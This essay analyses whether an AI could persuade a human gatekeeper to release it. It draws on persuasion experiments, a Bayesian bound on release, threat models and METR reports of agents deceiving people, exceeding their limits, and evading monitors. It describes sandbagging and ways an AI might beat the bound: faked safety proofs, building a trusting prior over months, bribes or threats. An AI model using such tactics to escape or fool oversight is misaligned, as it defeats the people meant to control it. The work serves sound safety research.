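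If an AI moves opinions by 13 points in a well-run test, it is able to do at least that well on that task, apart from sampling error. It might do better with a method nobody tried. Let *e*(*m*) be the average effect of a system when it uses method *m*, and define its capability as the largest such effect over all possible methods. Researchers can only test some of the methods, so

largest *e*(*m*) among the methods tested ≤ largest *e*(*m*) among all methods.

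The measured effect of AI persuasion is larger when researchers search for the most persuasive setup. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2. The researchers chose the combinations using one part of the data and measured their effect using another, to avoid exaggerating it by picking results that were high by luck.

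Further training can also reveal more persuasive ability. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that a model built with 100 times as much computing power as the largest current ones would gain about 3.2 points. Anyone who had tested only the weaker version would have underestimated what a model of that size could do. The researchers also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by using a second model to pick the most promising of several replies, and they think a less restricted version of this method would do better.

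A low score may also mean that a model is unwilling to do the task. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to do so in only 21 per cent of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average, so the model was able to persuade people even though it scored badly on the assigned task. The result shows a low propensity to mislead, which is valuable but might change with different instructions or further training.

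The most worrying possibility is that a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognised a persuasion test, and had some reason to hide its ability, could make deliberately weak arguments and score the same as a less capable model. Testers could check for this by training the model briefly on the task and seeing whether its score suddenly jumps, though a jump might also mean that it learned something new from the training. The absence of a jump would be reassuring but not conclusive.

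The lower bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Paid participants give an AI their attention for a quarter of an hour, but people who come across it elsewhere may close the window. Likewise, an effect of 13 points on policy opinions doesn't guarantee any success with a gatekeeper. The AI's lead over humans isn't a lower bound either, because better human persuaders would reduce it. The debaters and canvassers were typing to strangers, and a friend, an experienced negotiator or anyone speaking face to face might do better.

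## Whether there is an upper limit on persuasion

Experiments can show how well AI systems persuade people today, but judging the escape argument also requires knowing whether a determined gatekeeper's resistance (*r* in the earlier notation) has a limit that some system could exceed. Nobody can measure this directly because the most capable persuaders don't exist yet, so people argue from analogy, from theories of how listeners protect themselves, or from mathematics.

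### The chess analogy

Yudkowsky has long used chess to argue that we can predict who will win a contest without predicting the moves. An amateur who plays a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine. The amateur can still be almost certain of losing. On this view, the fact that nobody can think of words that would move a firm gatekeeper doesn't count against the escape argument, because we should expect not to think of them if the speaker is much cleverer than we are.

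The comparison with chess engines is a good answer to someone who says "I can't imagine what it would say", but it doesn't show that the AI can win. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw with a competent child. Even in chess, no engine can force checkmate with a lone king. The value of skill depends on the game and the starting position, and a gatekeeper may start from a very strong one. A chess player has to move, and any move may be a mistake, but a gatekeeper can answer every message with the same refusal. We are also confident in chess engines partly because they have beaten people many times, and no AI has a similar record against committed gatekeepers.

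Chess suits machines in other ways too. The rules fix what follows from each move, so an engine can work out a line of play exactly and practise against itself millions of times. Persuasion has no such rules, so a system has to guess how the listener will respond, and extra computing power helps only as far as its picture of that person is accurate. Practice is also slow because people take minutes to reply, and they may not reveal whether they have changed their minds.

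Developers could reduce this disadvantage. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently a system would have to learn to get something useful out of them. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the UK AI Security Institute won't let the researchers share most of their transcripts, partly because developers could train persuasion models on conversations labelled with how far each person was persuaded. Such data would give a system something like practice games, though most of the people in them wouldn't be guarding anything.

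### Resistance to unwelcome messages

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. If listening had regularly harmed listeners, they would have evolved to stop. Mercier concludes that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go against what an audience believes or wants. If he is right, a confined AI that asks for its freedom would probably meet firm resistance, because the listener has good reason to be on guard.

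However, people do lose their savings to fraudsters. A fraudster usually convinces someone that a harmful action will benefit them. Vigilance helps only if the listener notices that something is wrong, which may be harder when the speaker knows more than they do. Fraudsters also look for the few people who will believe them, and a theory about typical listeners doesn't cover those people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* accepts part of the sceptical case. It notes that existing attitudes and limited attention have historically made it hard to produce lasting changes of opinion on a large scale, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. But a gatekeeper's job may be to read what the AI writes, so limited attention protects a gatekeeper less than it protects the public.

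### A prediction about self-interest

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

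Machines greatly outperform people at chess because people calculate slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks depend so heavily on a human weakness. In forecasting and persuasion, they expect a lot of irreducible error, which no amount of skill can remove because the outcome is partly random. They think trained humans are already close to the limit this error sets.

AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. It argues that someone who had only seen their native village could not have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. It compares assuming a human-level limit to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is also the speed of light. Human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecaster or persuader.

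In a later post on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit. People improve with better tools, including AI, so progress in AI can raise human performance as well as AI performance. Most of the reply is about forecasting, where they think trained teams with fairly simple software can be nearly as accurate as possible. It is less clear why the same would be true of persuasion.

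AI Futures Project makes a good case that persuasion isn't limited to exactly the level of the best humans so far. But its examples would fit a limit slightly above that level just as well. For example, a cheetah can run more than twice as fast as any person but is still far slower than light.

### What the 2026 results test

AI systems have out-persuaded elite debaters on policy questions and professional canvassers on donations. These results don't refute the prediction, because people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus. The researchers call the donation decision "consequential but low-stakes".

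Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this objection before the 2026 experiments, so they didn't invent it to explain away the results. They criticised an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, because its persuasion tests required participants to give up little or nothing. In one test, for example, participants could give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any persuasion, so Narayanan and Kapoor thought such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could get people to do something dangerous.

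The details of the donation experiment support their caution. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. Much of the AI's lead therefore seems to have come from larger gifts by people who were willing to give something.

The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If trained humans were close to the limit of persuasion in general, an AI should not have beaten every group of experts it faced. Narayanan and Kapoor had called limits on speed irrelevant in most areas, yet the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Persuasion may resemble chess in this respect more than they expected.

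They could still be right about self-interest if people with something to lose resist so strongly that extra arguments stop helping. The experiments give mixed hints about this. The AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with it, at 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, although people who already agree have less room to move. Its lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, as a trained gatekeeper presumably would.

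The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind trained people who might use simple automated tools, but the persuaders in the experiments couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed them down.

A fair test would first need a definition of "against their own self-interest." If the phrase covers only actions that people believe will harm them when they act, it leaves out most fraud and probably most ways a gatekeeper might be talked into releasing an AI. If it covers any action that actually harms them, researchers would have to leave participants worse off, and no ethics committee would allow much of that. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. An AI that succeeded only by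 raising the subject every day for a year might not count against their claim.

Even if AI turns out to be about as persuasive as trained humans, as some predict, a gatekeeper might still release an AI, because trained humans sometimes talk people into things that harm them.

### A bound from Bayesian persuasion

Economists have studied a kind of persuasion that has a strict limit, however clever the speaker is. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty and will convict if that estimate reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must then report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

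If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that an incriminating result is equally likely to come from either group, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

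The prosecutor can't do better than 60 per cent. Evidence can raise or lower a rational person's confidence, but her expected confidence after seeing it must equal her confidence before. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident, she should be more confident already. Any chance of an increase must therefore be balanced by a chance of a decrease.

The same rule limits what an AI can do with a rational gatekeeper. Let *p* be the gatekeeper's initial probability that release is safe, *t* the probability at which they would release the AI, and *q* the chance that the conversation takes them to *t* or higher. The belief can never fall below zero, so its expected value afterwards is at least *q* × *t*. Since that expected value must equal *p*,

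*q* × *t* ≤ *p*, and therefore *q* ≤ *p* / *t*.

A gatekeeper who starts at 2 per cent confidence and requires 90 per cent to release the AI will do so with a probability of at most 0.02 / 0.9, or about 2.2 per cent. For one who starts at 30 per cent, the bound is about 33 per cent.

The formula doesn't include the AI's intelligence, so a superintelligence may come closer to the bound than a salesman would, but it can't exceed it if the assumptions hold. The bound also applies to any number of conversations with the same gatekeeper, so repeated attempts on one person can't raise the total chance of success above it, as independent attempts could.

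Most of the systems released at the bound are safe. Suppose that 1,000 confined systems each talk to a gatekeeper who starts with a 2 per cent credence that the system is safe, and that this prior is accurate, so 20 of them are safe. At most, all 20 get out, along with about 2 of the 980 dangerous ones, because a threshold of 90 per cent allows at most one dangerous release in ten. A dangerous system then has about a 0.2 per cent chance of release. If the gatekeepers required 99 per cent, the overall bound would hardly change, but a dangerous system's chance would fall to about 0.02 per cent.

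### Where the assumptions fail

The bound depends on four assumptions:

1. The gatekeeper updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. The gatekeeper knows how the speaker chooses its messages.
3. The gatekeeper's prior is sound.
4. Release depends only on the gatekeeper's belief that it is safe.

Formal models of persuasion usually assume that listeners understand how the information they receive is generated and respond to it rationally. Kamenica (2019) concentrates on such listeners in a review of Bayesian persuasion, and Little (2023), in a survey of formal models, also assumes that listeners understand the speaker's strategy. These assumptions make it possible to work out what information alone can do, but they don't describe everyone who might guard an AI.

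People often fail to follow Bayes' rule, as the Linda experiment showed. In the persuasion experiments, people changed their views more when they heard more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A Bayesian who knew that an AI could produce dozens of claims for either side would give little weight to the number of claims. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, one commenter warns that an AI's moves might cause a judge to stop updating as a Bayesian would. Another points out that the model requires a list of possible states of the world in advance. If an AI mentions a possibility that the gatekeeper had never considered, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what probability the gatekeeper should give it.

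A mistake about how the speaker chooses its messages can be much more serious. Suppose an AI offers what looks like a proof that it is safe. The gatekeeper, who starts at 2 per cent, thinks a safe system would always be able to offer one and a dangerous system could fake one only 1 time in 500. Bayes' rule then gives

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.002) ≈ 0.91,

which is above the threshold of 90 per cent. If dangerous systems can in fact fake the proof every time, the gatekeeper will release every system that comes along, and the bound of 2.2 per cent is worthless. The gatekeeper has done the arithmetic correctly but has underestimated the AI. This mistake becomes easier to make as AI improves, because people find it harder to know what a more capable system could fake.

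The LessWrong discussion also notes that Bayesian persuasion assumes a truthful speaker. Kamenica and Gentzkow do assume that the speaker can't hide or distort the result, but the upper bound doesn't depend on this. If a gatekeeper knows how often an AI would lie, they can discount its messages, and their expected belief still equals their prior. Lies break the bound only when the gatekeeper misjudges how likely the AI is to lie.

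An inaccurate prior also does damage. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies speakers and listeners who start from different beliefs. In the simplest case, a gatekeeper thinks 30 per cent of systems are safe when only 2 per cent are. The AI could then persuade the gatekeeper to release every safe system and about 4.8 per cent of the dangerous ones, or 6.7 per cent of all systems. The gatekeeper would think that nine in ten of the released systems were safe, when seven in ten would be dangerous. Months of helpful behaviour could produce such a prior before the AI mentioned release.

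The fourth assumption leaves out most of the ways people influence one another. Kamenica distinguishes three: changing someone's incentives, making an action easier and providing information. The bound covers only information, and Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly exclude payments. A gatekeeper who takes a bribe, gives in to a threat or feels sorry for the AI may release it while still believing it is dangerous. The petition experiments showed that what moves people to act doesn't always change their opinions.

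The AI might also lower the threshold. If a harmful release would be nine times as bad as a safe one would be good, it makes sense to require 90 per cent confidence that release is safe. If the AI convinces the gatekeeper that the harm and the benefit are equally large, the threshold falls to 50 per cent and the bound for a 2 per cent prior rises from 2.2 to 4 per cent. This increase is fairly small, so strong initial suspicion still protects a gatekeeper whom the AI has made optimistic about the benefits.

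### The chance that the bound is wrong

A calculated bound is only as reliable as the argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, while the reader wants to know the probability of the catastrophe. Let *X* be the event and *A* mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

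The second term represents model error. In their example, a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

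For the gatekeeper with a 2 per cent prior, let *X* be release and *A* mean that the four assumptions hold well enough for the bound to apply. Suppose we are 80 per cent confident of this and think there is a 30 per cent chance of release otherwise. With these invented values,

P(release) ≤ 0.022 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.078,

or about 7.8 per cent. The second term contributes 6 of those percentage points. Making the gatekeeper stricter barely helps, since a threshold of 99 per cent lowers the total only to 7.6. If better evidence about the assumptions raised our confidence from 80 to 90 per cent, the total would fall to 5.

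The result also depends heavily on the chance of release if the bound fails, which nobody has measured. The total would be about 2.8 per cent if that chance were 5 per cent, and about 20 per cent if it were 90 per cent.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error in the argument could just as easily make the true probability lower, but a reported chance of one in a billion leaves almost no room for that. The same is roughly true of a 2.2 per cent bound. But for the gatekeeper who starts at 30 per cent, the same invented values give a total of about 33 per cent, practically the same as the bound itself.

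A second objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as risky. But people have a plausible account of how an AI could talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, so that reply doesn't remove the concern here.

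To help find errors, Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The persuasion bound requires only one division, so a calculation error is unlikely. The theory is that people reason as Bayesians, and the model reduces the gatekeeper to one belief and a fixed threshold. Neither has to be exactly right, just as Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes without being exactly right. Bayes' rule may describe quite well how an engineer reads a test report, but it is less likely to describe how the same engineer responds to months of conversation with a system pursuing a goal.

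### Atmospheric ignition and colliders

Physicists have used bounds to assess possible catastrophes that nobody could safely test. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, some of the bomb's designers asked whether it could start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the air. They could rule this out without predicting the explosion in detail, by showing that heated air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. In a report written up in 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that losses would exceed gains at every temperature they considered, although at the most extreme temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

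Nine years after Trinity, designers from the same laboratory badly underestimated the energy of the Castle Bravo test. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers expected the equivalent of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but the test released 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

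Some people similarly feared that a particle collider might create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than a collider can produce. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, one influential analysis put the risk from exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

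That argument needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere, more than a million times the estimated risk. Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. They corrected for this and obtained a bound that was even lower, one in a trillion per year.

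Giddings and Mangano made a more robust case that the Large Hadron Collider was safe by using three arguments in sequence, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to occur. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the black hole would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and any danger would have become evident. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

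Even so, a tiny probability from such an argument shouldn't be taken at face value, because the argument itself may be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the argument had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument meant a one in a million chance of disaster, the total probability would be about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

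Physics still supports much firmer bounds than psychology does. The conservation of energy applies to both air and steel, and physicists have tested it in many other settings, whereas people are already known to depart from Bayes' rule. Gatekeepers also differ from one another in ways that protons do not, so a bound that holds for most gatekeepers may not hold for the one the AI talks to.

The cosmic-ray argument works because nature has already produced collisions more energetic than those in the collider. The nearest equivalent for persuasion is the long history of fraudsters, interrogators and cult leaders. Their failures are some evidence of how people resist human persuaders, but there is no record of people resisting a persuader stronger than any human.

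If an argument that a collider is safe has a flaw, a disaster still requires nature to happen to be dangerous in just the way the argument missed. An AI that wanted to get out could search for flaws in the argument for a limit on persuasion, such as a gatekeeper who doesn't fit the assumptions or an approach the model leaves out. The chance of release if the limit fails could therefore be high, even though a flaw in a physics argument would probably be harmless.

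## What makes a threat model evidence-based

No known limit on persuasion is firm enough to rule out the escape argument, and nobody has tested the argument directly. But persuasion is only one step between an AI and a harm, and people can often check the other steps. Security engineers describe them in a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with which abilities and by exploiting which weaknesses.

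### The parts of a threat model

Threat models come from computer security. After people began sharing computers in the early 1960s, some users looked for weaknesses to exploit, and engineers had to decide which ones to fix first. By the 1990s, engineers were drawing possible attacks as trees. In Bruce Schneier's 1998 attack trees, the root is the attacker's goal and the leaves are ways of reaching it. The next year, two security specialists at Microsoft produced STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack, such as impersonating someone or tampering with data.

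The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes risk as a chain. A threat source with a capability, an intent and a target starts an event. The event causes harm if it exploits a weakness and existing controls don't stop it. NIST's definition of a vulnerability, as quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in computers, so a rule that lets one tired engineer approve a risky request would count.

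Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to write code, and one of its engineers can give the agent wider access to the company's computers. A threat model for escape by persuasion would then have these parts:

- Source of harm: the agent.
- Ability: it can persuade someone to approve a request they should refuse.
- Access: it exchanges messages with the engineer.
- Weakness: the engineer can approve the request alone.
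- Steps: the agent asks for wider access, the engineer agrees, and the agent uses the access in a way the company would not allow.
- Harm: the company loses control of part of its code or computers.

It helps to choose the harm first, even though it comes last in the chain, because "the AI got out" leaves the loss unspecified. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) begins with six losses unacceptable to an AI developer. They include lost revenue and a damaged reputation, but the analysis focuses on two others, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code.

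*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that threat models usually assume an adversary who intends harm. But an AI could cause harm without intending to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a case where an AI understands a system better than the person controlling it, recognises that an instruction would breach a safety rule, and does not comply. The person has lost control of the AI even though it isn't hostile.

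Both of these loss-of-control papers use a kind of accident analysis for finding unsafe interactions between controllers and the things they control. One standard question is how a controller might act unsafely despite having correct information. A gatekeeper who knows what the AI is and releases it anyway is one example, so the method can cover persuasion without assuming malice. The method doesn't guarantee a complete list of causes, and the table of causes in the 2025 paper is labeled preliminary and non-exhaustive.

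### How a threat model differs from a story

An analyst turning the screenwriter's escape story into a threat model would probably drop the secret project and the night shift. They would keep the claim that one engineer can connect the machine to the internet without anyone else's approval, because the company can check this in its own permissions. If the claim is false, the harm cannot happen this way.

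If two people must approve the connection, a screenwriter could simply write in a second gullible engineer. An analyst can consider that possibility too, but has to add it to the threat model as a new step, so readers can see that the AI now has the harder task of reaching and persuading both people.

A threat model is evidence-based to the extent that its steps are separate claims, each tied to something people can observe, so that a finding can rule out a step. A step such as "the AI becomes irresistibly persuasive" does not meet this standard if nobody can name an observation that would count against it, even if it appears as a box in a diagram. When a finding rules out a step, the analyst should lower the estimate of the risk before looking for another route to the same outcome.

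### Converting the escape argument

The escape argument has four premises, about the AI's aims, its channel to a gatekeeper, its ability to persuade and the harm that would follow. For the software company, each premise becomes a narrower claim about a particular agent and particular staff.

| Premise | What to observe | Result that would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Whether agents seek access their task doesn't call for, in real work as well as in tests | Long records of real work, checked by outsiders, in which agents that reach a limit report it and stop |
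| Channel | Who exchanges messages with the agent and what each person can approve | An audit showing that nobody who talks to the agent can widen its access alone |
| Persuasion | How often people with real authority approve a request they should refuse, compared with a neutral conversation | A large preregistered study in which the agent hardly raises that rate, repeated for each new model |
| Harm | What the agent could do with the access, and how quickly the company could take it back | Repeated drills in which staff find and remove the access before serious damage occurs |

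There is fairly good evidence that AI agents overreach, but only weak evidence that they have more ambitious aims. *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers March to June and draws on public reports, incidents that companies disclosed privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment, which include many staged tests.

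This matters less for the software company, because an agent with no goal beyond finishing its task could still press an engineer for access that the task doesn't justify. The premise about the AI's aims is therefore easier to support here than in the original story, where the AI wants its freedom. The harm may also be smaller, since such an agent might have no use for the access once the task is done.

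The channel premise is the easiest to check, at least for the company, which has a record of who can approve what. Outsiders see much less. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could redact that information, and until they approved its release, they could withdraw without any public notice. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. The report is still the best public evidence of its kind, but it is not an audit of who could approve what.

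There is plenty of evidence on persuasion, but most of it comes from strangers with little to lose. A study of engineers would fill part of that gap, but its results would apply only to the models and staff it tested. METR found that agents did much worse on challenges requiring strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries than on software tasks with results that are easy to check. This is mildly reassuring because an agent might need those abilities to win over a suspicious gatekeeper, though it might not need them if the gatekeeper weren't suspicious.

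The evidence on harm is fairly direct but will soon be out of date. METR assessed whether agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. In particular, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

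METR also had a researcher stand in for an AI model, as in the AI-box games, but this time against safeguards that a company actually used. The researcher worked inside Anthropic and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Companies could run a similar exercise on their approval procedures.

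A tree shows how much each finding would change. If the agent can also break in by technical means, serious harm follows when

*A* and *H* and [(*C* and *P*) or (*W* and *K*)],

where *A*, *C*, *P* and *H* are the aims, channel, persuasion and harm premises, *W* is a technical weakness and *K* is the skill to exploit it. Engineers call the smallest combinations that produce the unwanted event minimal cut sets. There are two here, {*A*, *C*, *P*, *H*} and {*A*, *W*, *K*, *H*}. Proof that no agent could persuade the engineer would remove only the combination that contains *P*, while evidence against *A* or *H* would remove both.

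The unauthorised-access incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 support concern about agents exceeding their limits, but the reported routes were mainly technical.

### Gaps in current practice

Touzet and colleagues describe risk modelling as two connected tasks. Analysts build scenarios that trace a hazard to a harm, and estimate how likely and severe each scenario is. A well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order, the points where safeguards might work or fail, and the final harm. AI researchers usually do the two tasks separately. Published scenarios tend to focus on one field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and often leave out part of the chain.

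Published estimates mostly measure what models can do. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The persuasion experiments, for example, measure an average shift in opinion, but not who can grant access, what safeguards exist or how much damage an agent could do. A system with a lower score could be more dangerous if its developer connected it to more people with the power to help it.

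Some developers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a given use. Touzet and colleagues don't consider these a substitute for risk models. Someone writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to support the claim of safety, while someone building scenarios looks for all the ways the system could fail. Safety cases also often replace an untestable claim with a related, testable one. For example, a developer might want to claim that an agent couldn't talk its engineers into granting access, but test only how much the agent changes strangers' opinions.

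It is also easy to leave persuasion out of a safety case altogether. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested a new method by working on a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They then compared their work with British government guidance on insider risk, the danger posed by an organisation's own people, and were surprised to find that they hadn't considered whether the AI might have a malign influence on employees. They had missed this despite brainstorming objections to the case beforehand, which is a good reason to compare a threat model with work from other fields.

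Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to combine the separate measurements. They score a model's misaligned motives, its harm-enabling capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, then multiply the three scores. Persuasion is one of five aspects of evasion, alongside deception and sabotage. The overall score is zero if any factor is zero, much as the escape argument fails if any premise is false. This score is not the probability of losing control.

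Across 13 models, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at about 0.54 to 0.95. The researchers built each scenario by combining one aspect from each of their three factors, and counted a failure only when the model achieved a harmful objective and got past the monitor. Their theory of how control fails therefore shaped both the score and the test of the score. The monitor was another AI model reviewing a completed record, so the simulations didn't test whether a person would give in.

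Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations each combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risks. Such guarantees are hard to give for an AI model, because even its developers can't fully explain its behaviour. But a company can guarantee more about the permissions it gives an agent than about the model itself. If its software requires two people to approve any change, persuading one of them isn't enough. The agent might still persuade both or find a flaw in the software, so the threat model should include those routes.

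### Four levels of epistemic access

A threat model for an existing coding agent is much easier to check than one for a superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues describe the difference in terms of epistemic access, the means by which someone can evaluate a claim in time to inform a decision. They distinguish four levels of access, which depend on whether the system exists and whether people can observe and test it.

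| System | Evidence available | How people can judge a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exists and can be tested directly | Measurements, tests and operating experience with the system itself | Check it against the system |
| 2. Exists but cannot be tested exhaustively | Tests under limited conditions, plus experience with similar systems | Check part of it and state the remaining doubt |
| 3. Does not exist yet but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components, mature theory and established practice | Ask whether the argument is reasonable in light of precedent |
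| 4. Unprecedented in kind | Analogies, base rates of comparable transitions, and theoretical argument | Review the reasoning and the process by which people reached agreement |

There is still evidence at the higher levels, but less of it is about the system itself. All models use simplifications, such as treating a planet as a single point. When people can test a system directly, they can measure how much error a simplification causes. An account of an unprecedented system depends entirely on its simplifications, and people disagree about whether these are even roughly right. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend spending more effort on examining the simplifications when nobody can test the system.

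The parts of the escape argument can be at different levels. The software company can test directly whether its permissions require two approvals. Its current agent exists, but nobody can test every conversation the agent might have with every engineer. Next year's agent may be of a known kind, and then researchers can look at the trend across earlier models and ask whether the factors that make them persuasive are still improving. A superintelligence would probably be unprecedented, and the main evidence about its persuasive ability is the kind discussed in the previous section, such as the chess analogy and the bound from Bayesian persuasion.

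People often move between these levels without noticing. Someone who sees an AI succeed against debaters and concludes that a superintelligence could talk its way out of any box has moved from the second level to the fourth, and only an analogy or a theory connects the two. A sceptic who treats a current model's failure as evidence that a superintelligence would also fail makes the same jump.

It's also debatable which past cases a future AI should be compared with. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology will tend to treat each new model as a successor to the last, and so expect past experience to remain a useful guide. But those who expect a sudden jump in ability will think that experience stops being useful just when it matters most.

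Regulators already license systems that nobody has built yet, based on predecessors, component tests and mature theory. Barrett and colleagues suggest designing AI systems and decisions to make more of what matters testable, for example by deploying a system gradually. In their trial, they couldn't justify RobotCorp's original plan to deploy the coding agent, so they changed the decision to one about investing in more safeguards and gathering evidence. For an AI that asks for wider access, the equivalent would be a small, temporary permission that the company can withdraw.

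### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Barrett and colleagues then tested their method on a harder case, the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They interpreted its central claim to be that a superintelligence built by anyone using current techniques would cause a civilisational catastrophe. They divided this claim into four subclaims, all of which must be true for the central claim to hold.

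1. Reachable: current techniques can produce superintelligence.
2. Unaligned: its goals will not protect human survival. It need not hate people, because indifference is enough.
3. Overpowers: it gains a decisive advantage over humanity and evades containment.
4. Irreversible: the first lethal failure is final, and the AI hides its misalignment until people have already lost control.

Persuasion is only one way an AI could evade containment, so the book's argument could hold even if no AI could ever persuade a gatekeeper. If an AI did persuade a gatekeeper to release it, that would establish only part of the "overpowers" subclaim, because the AI would still need a decisive advantage over everyone outside.

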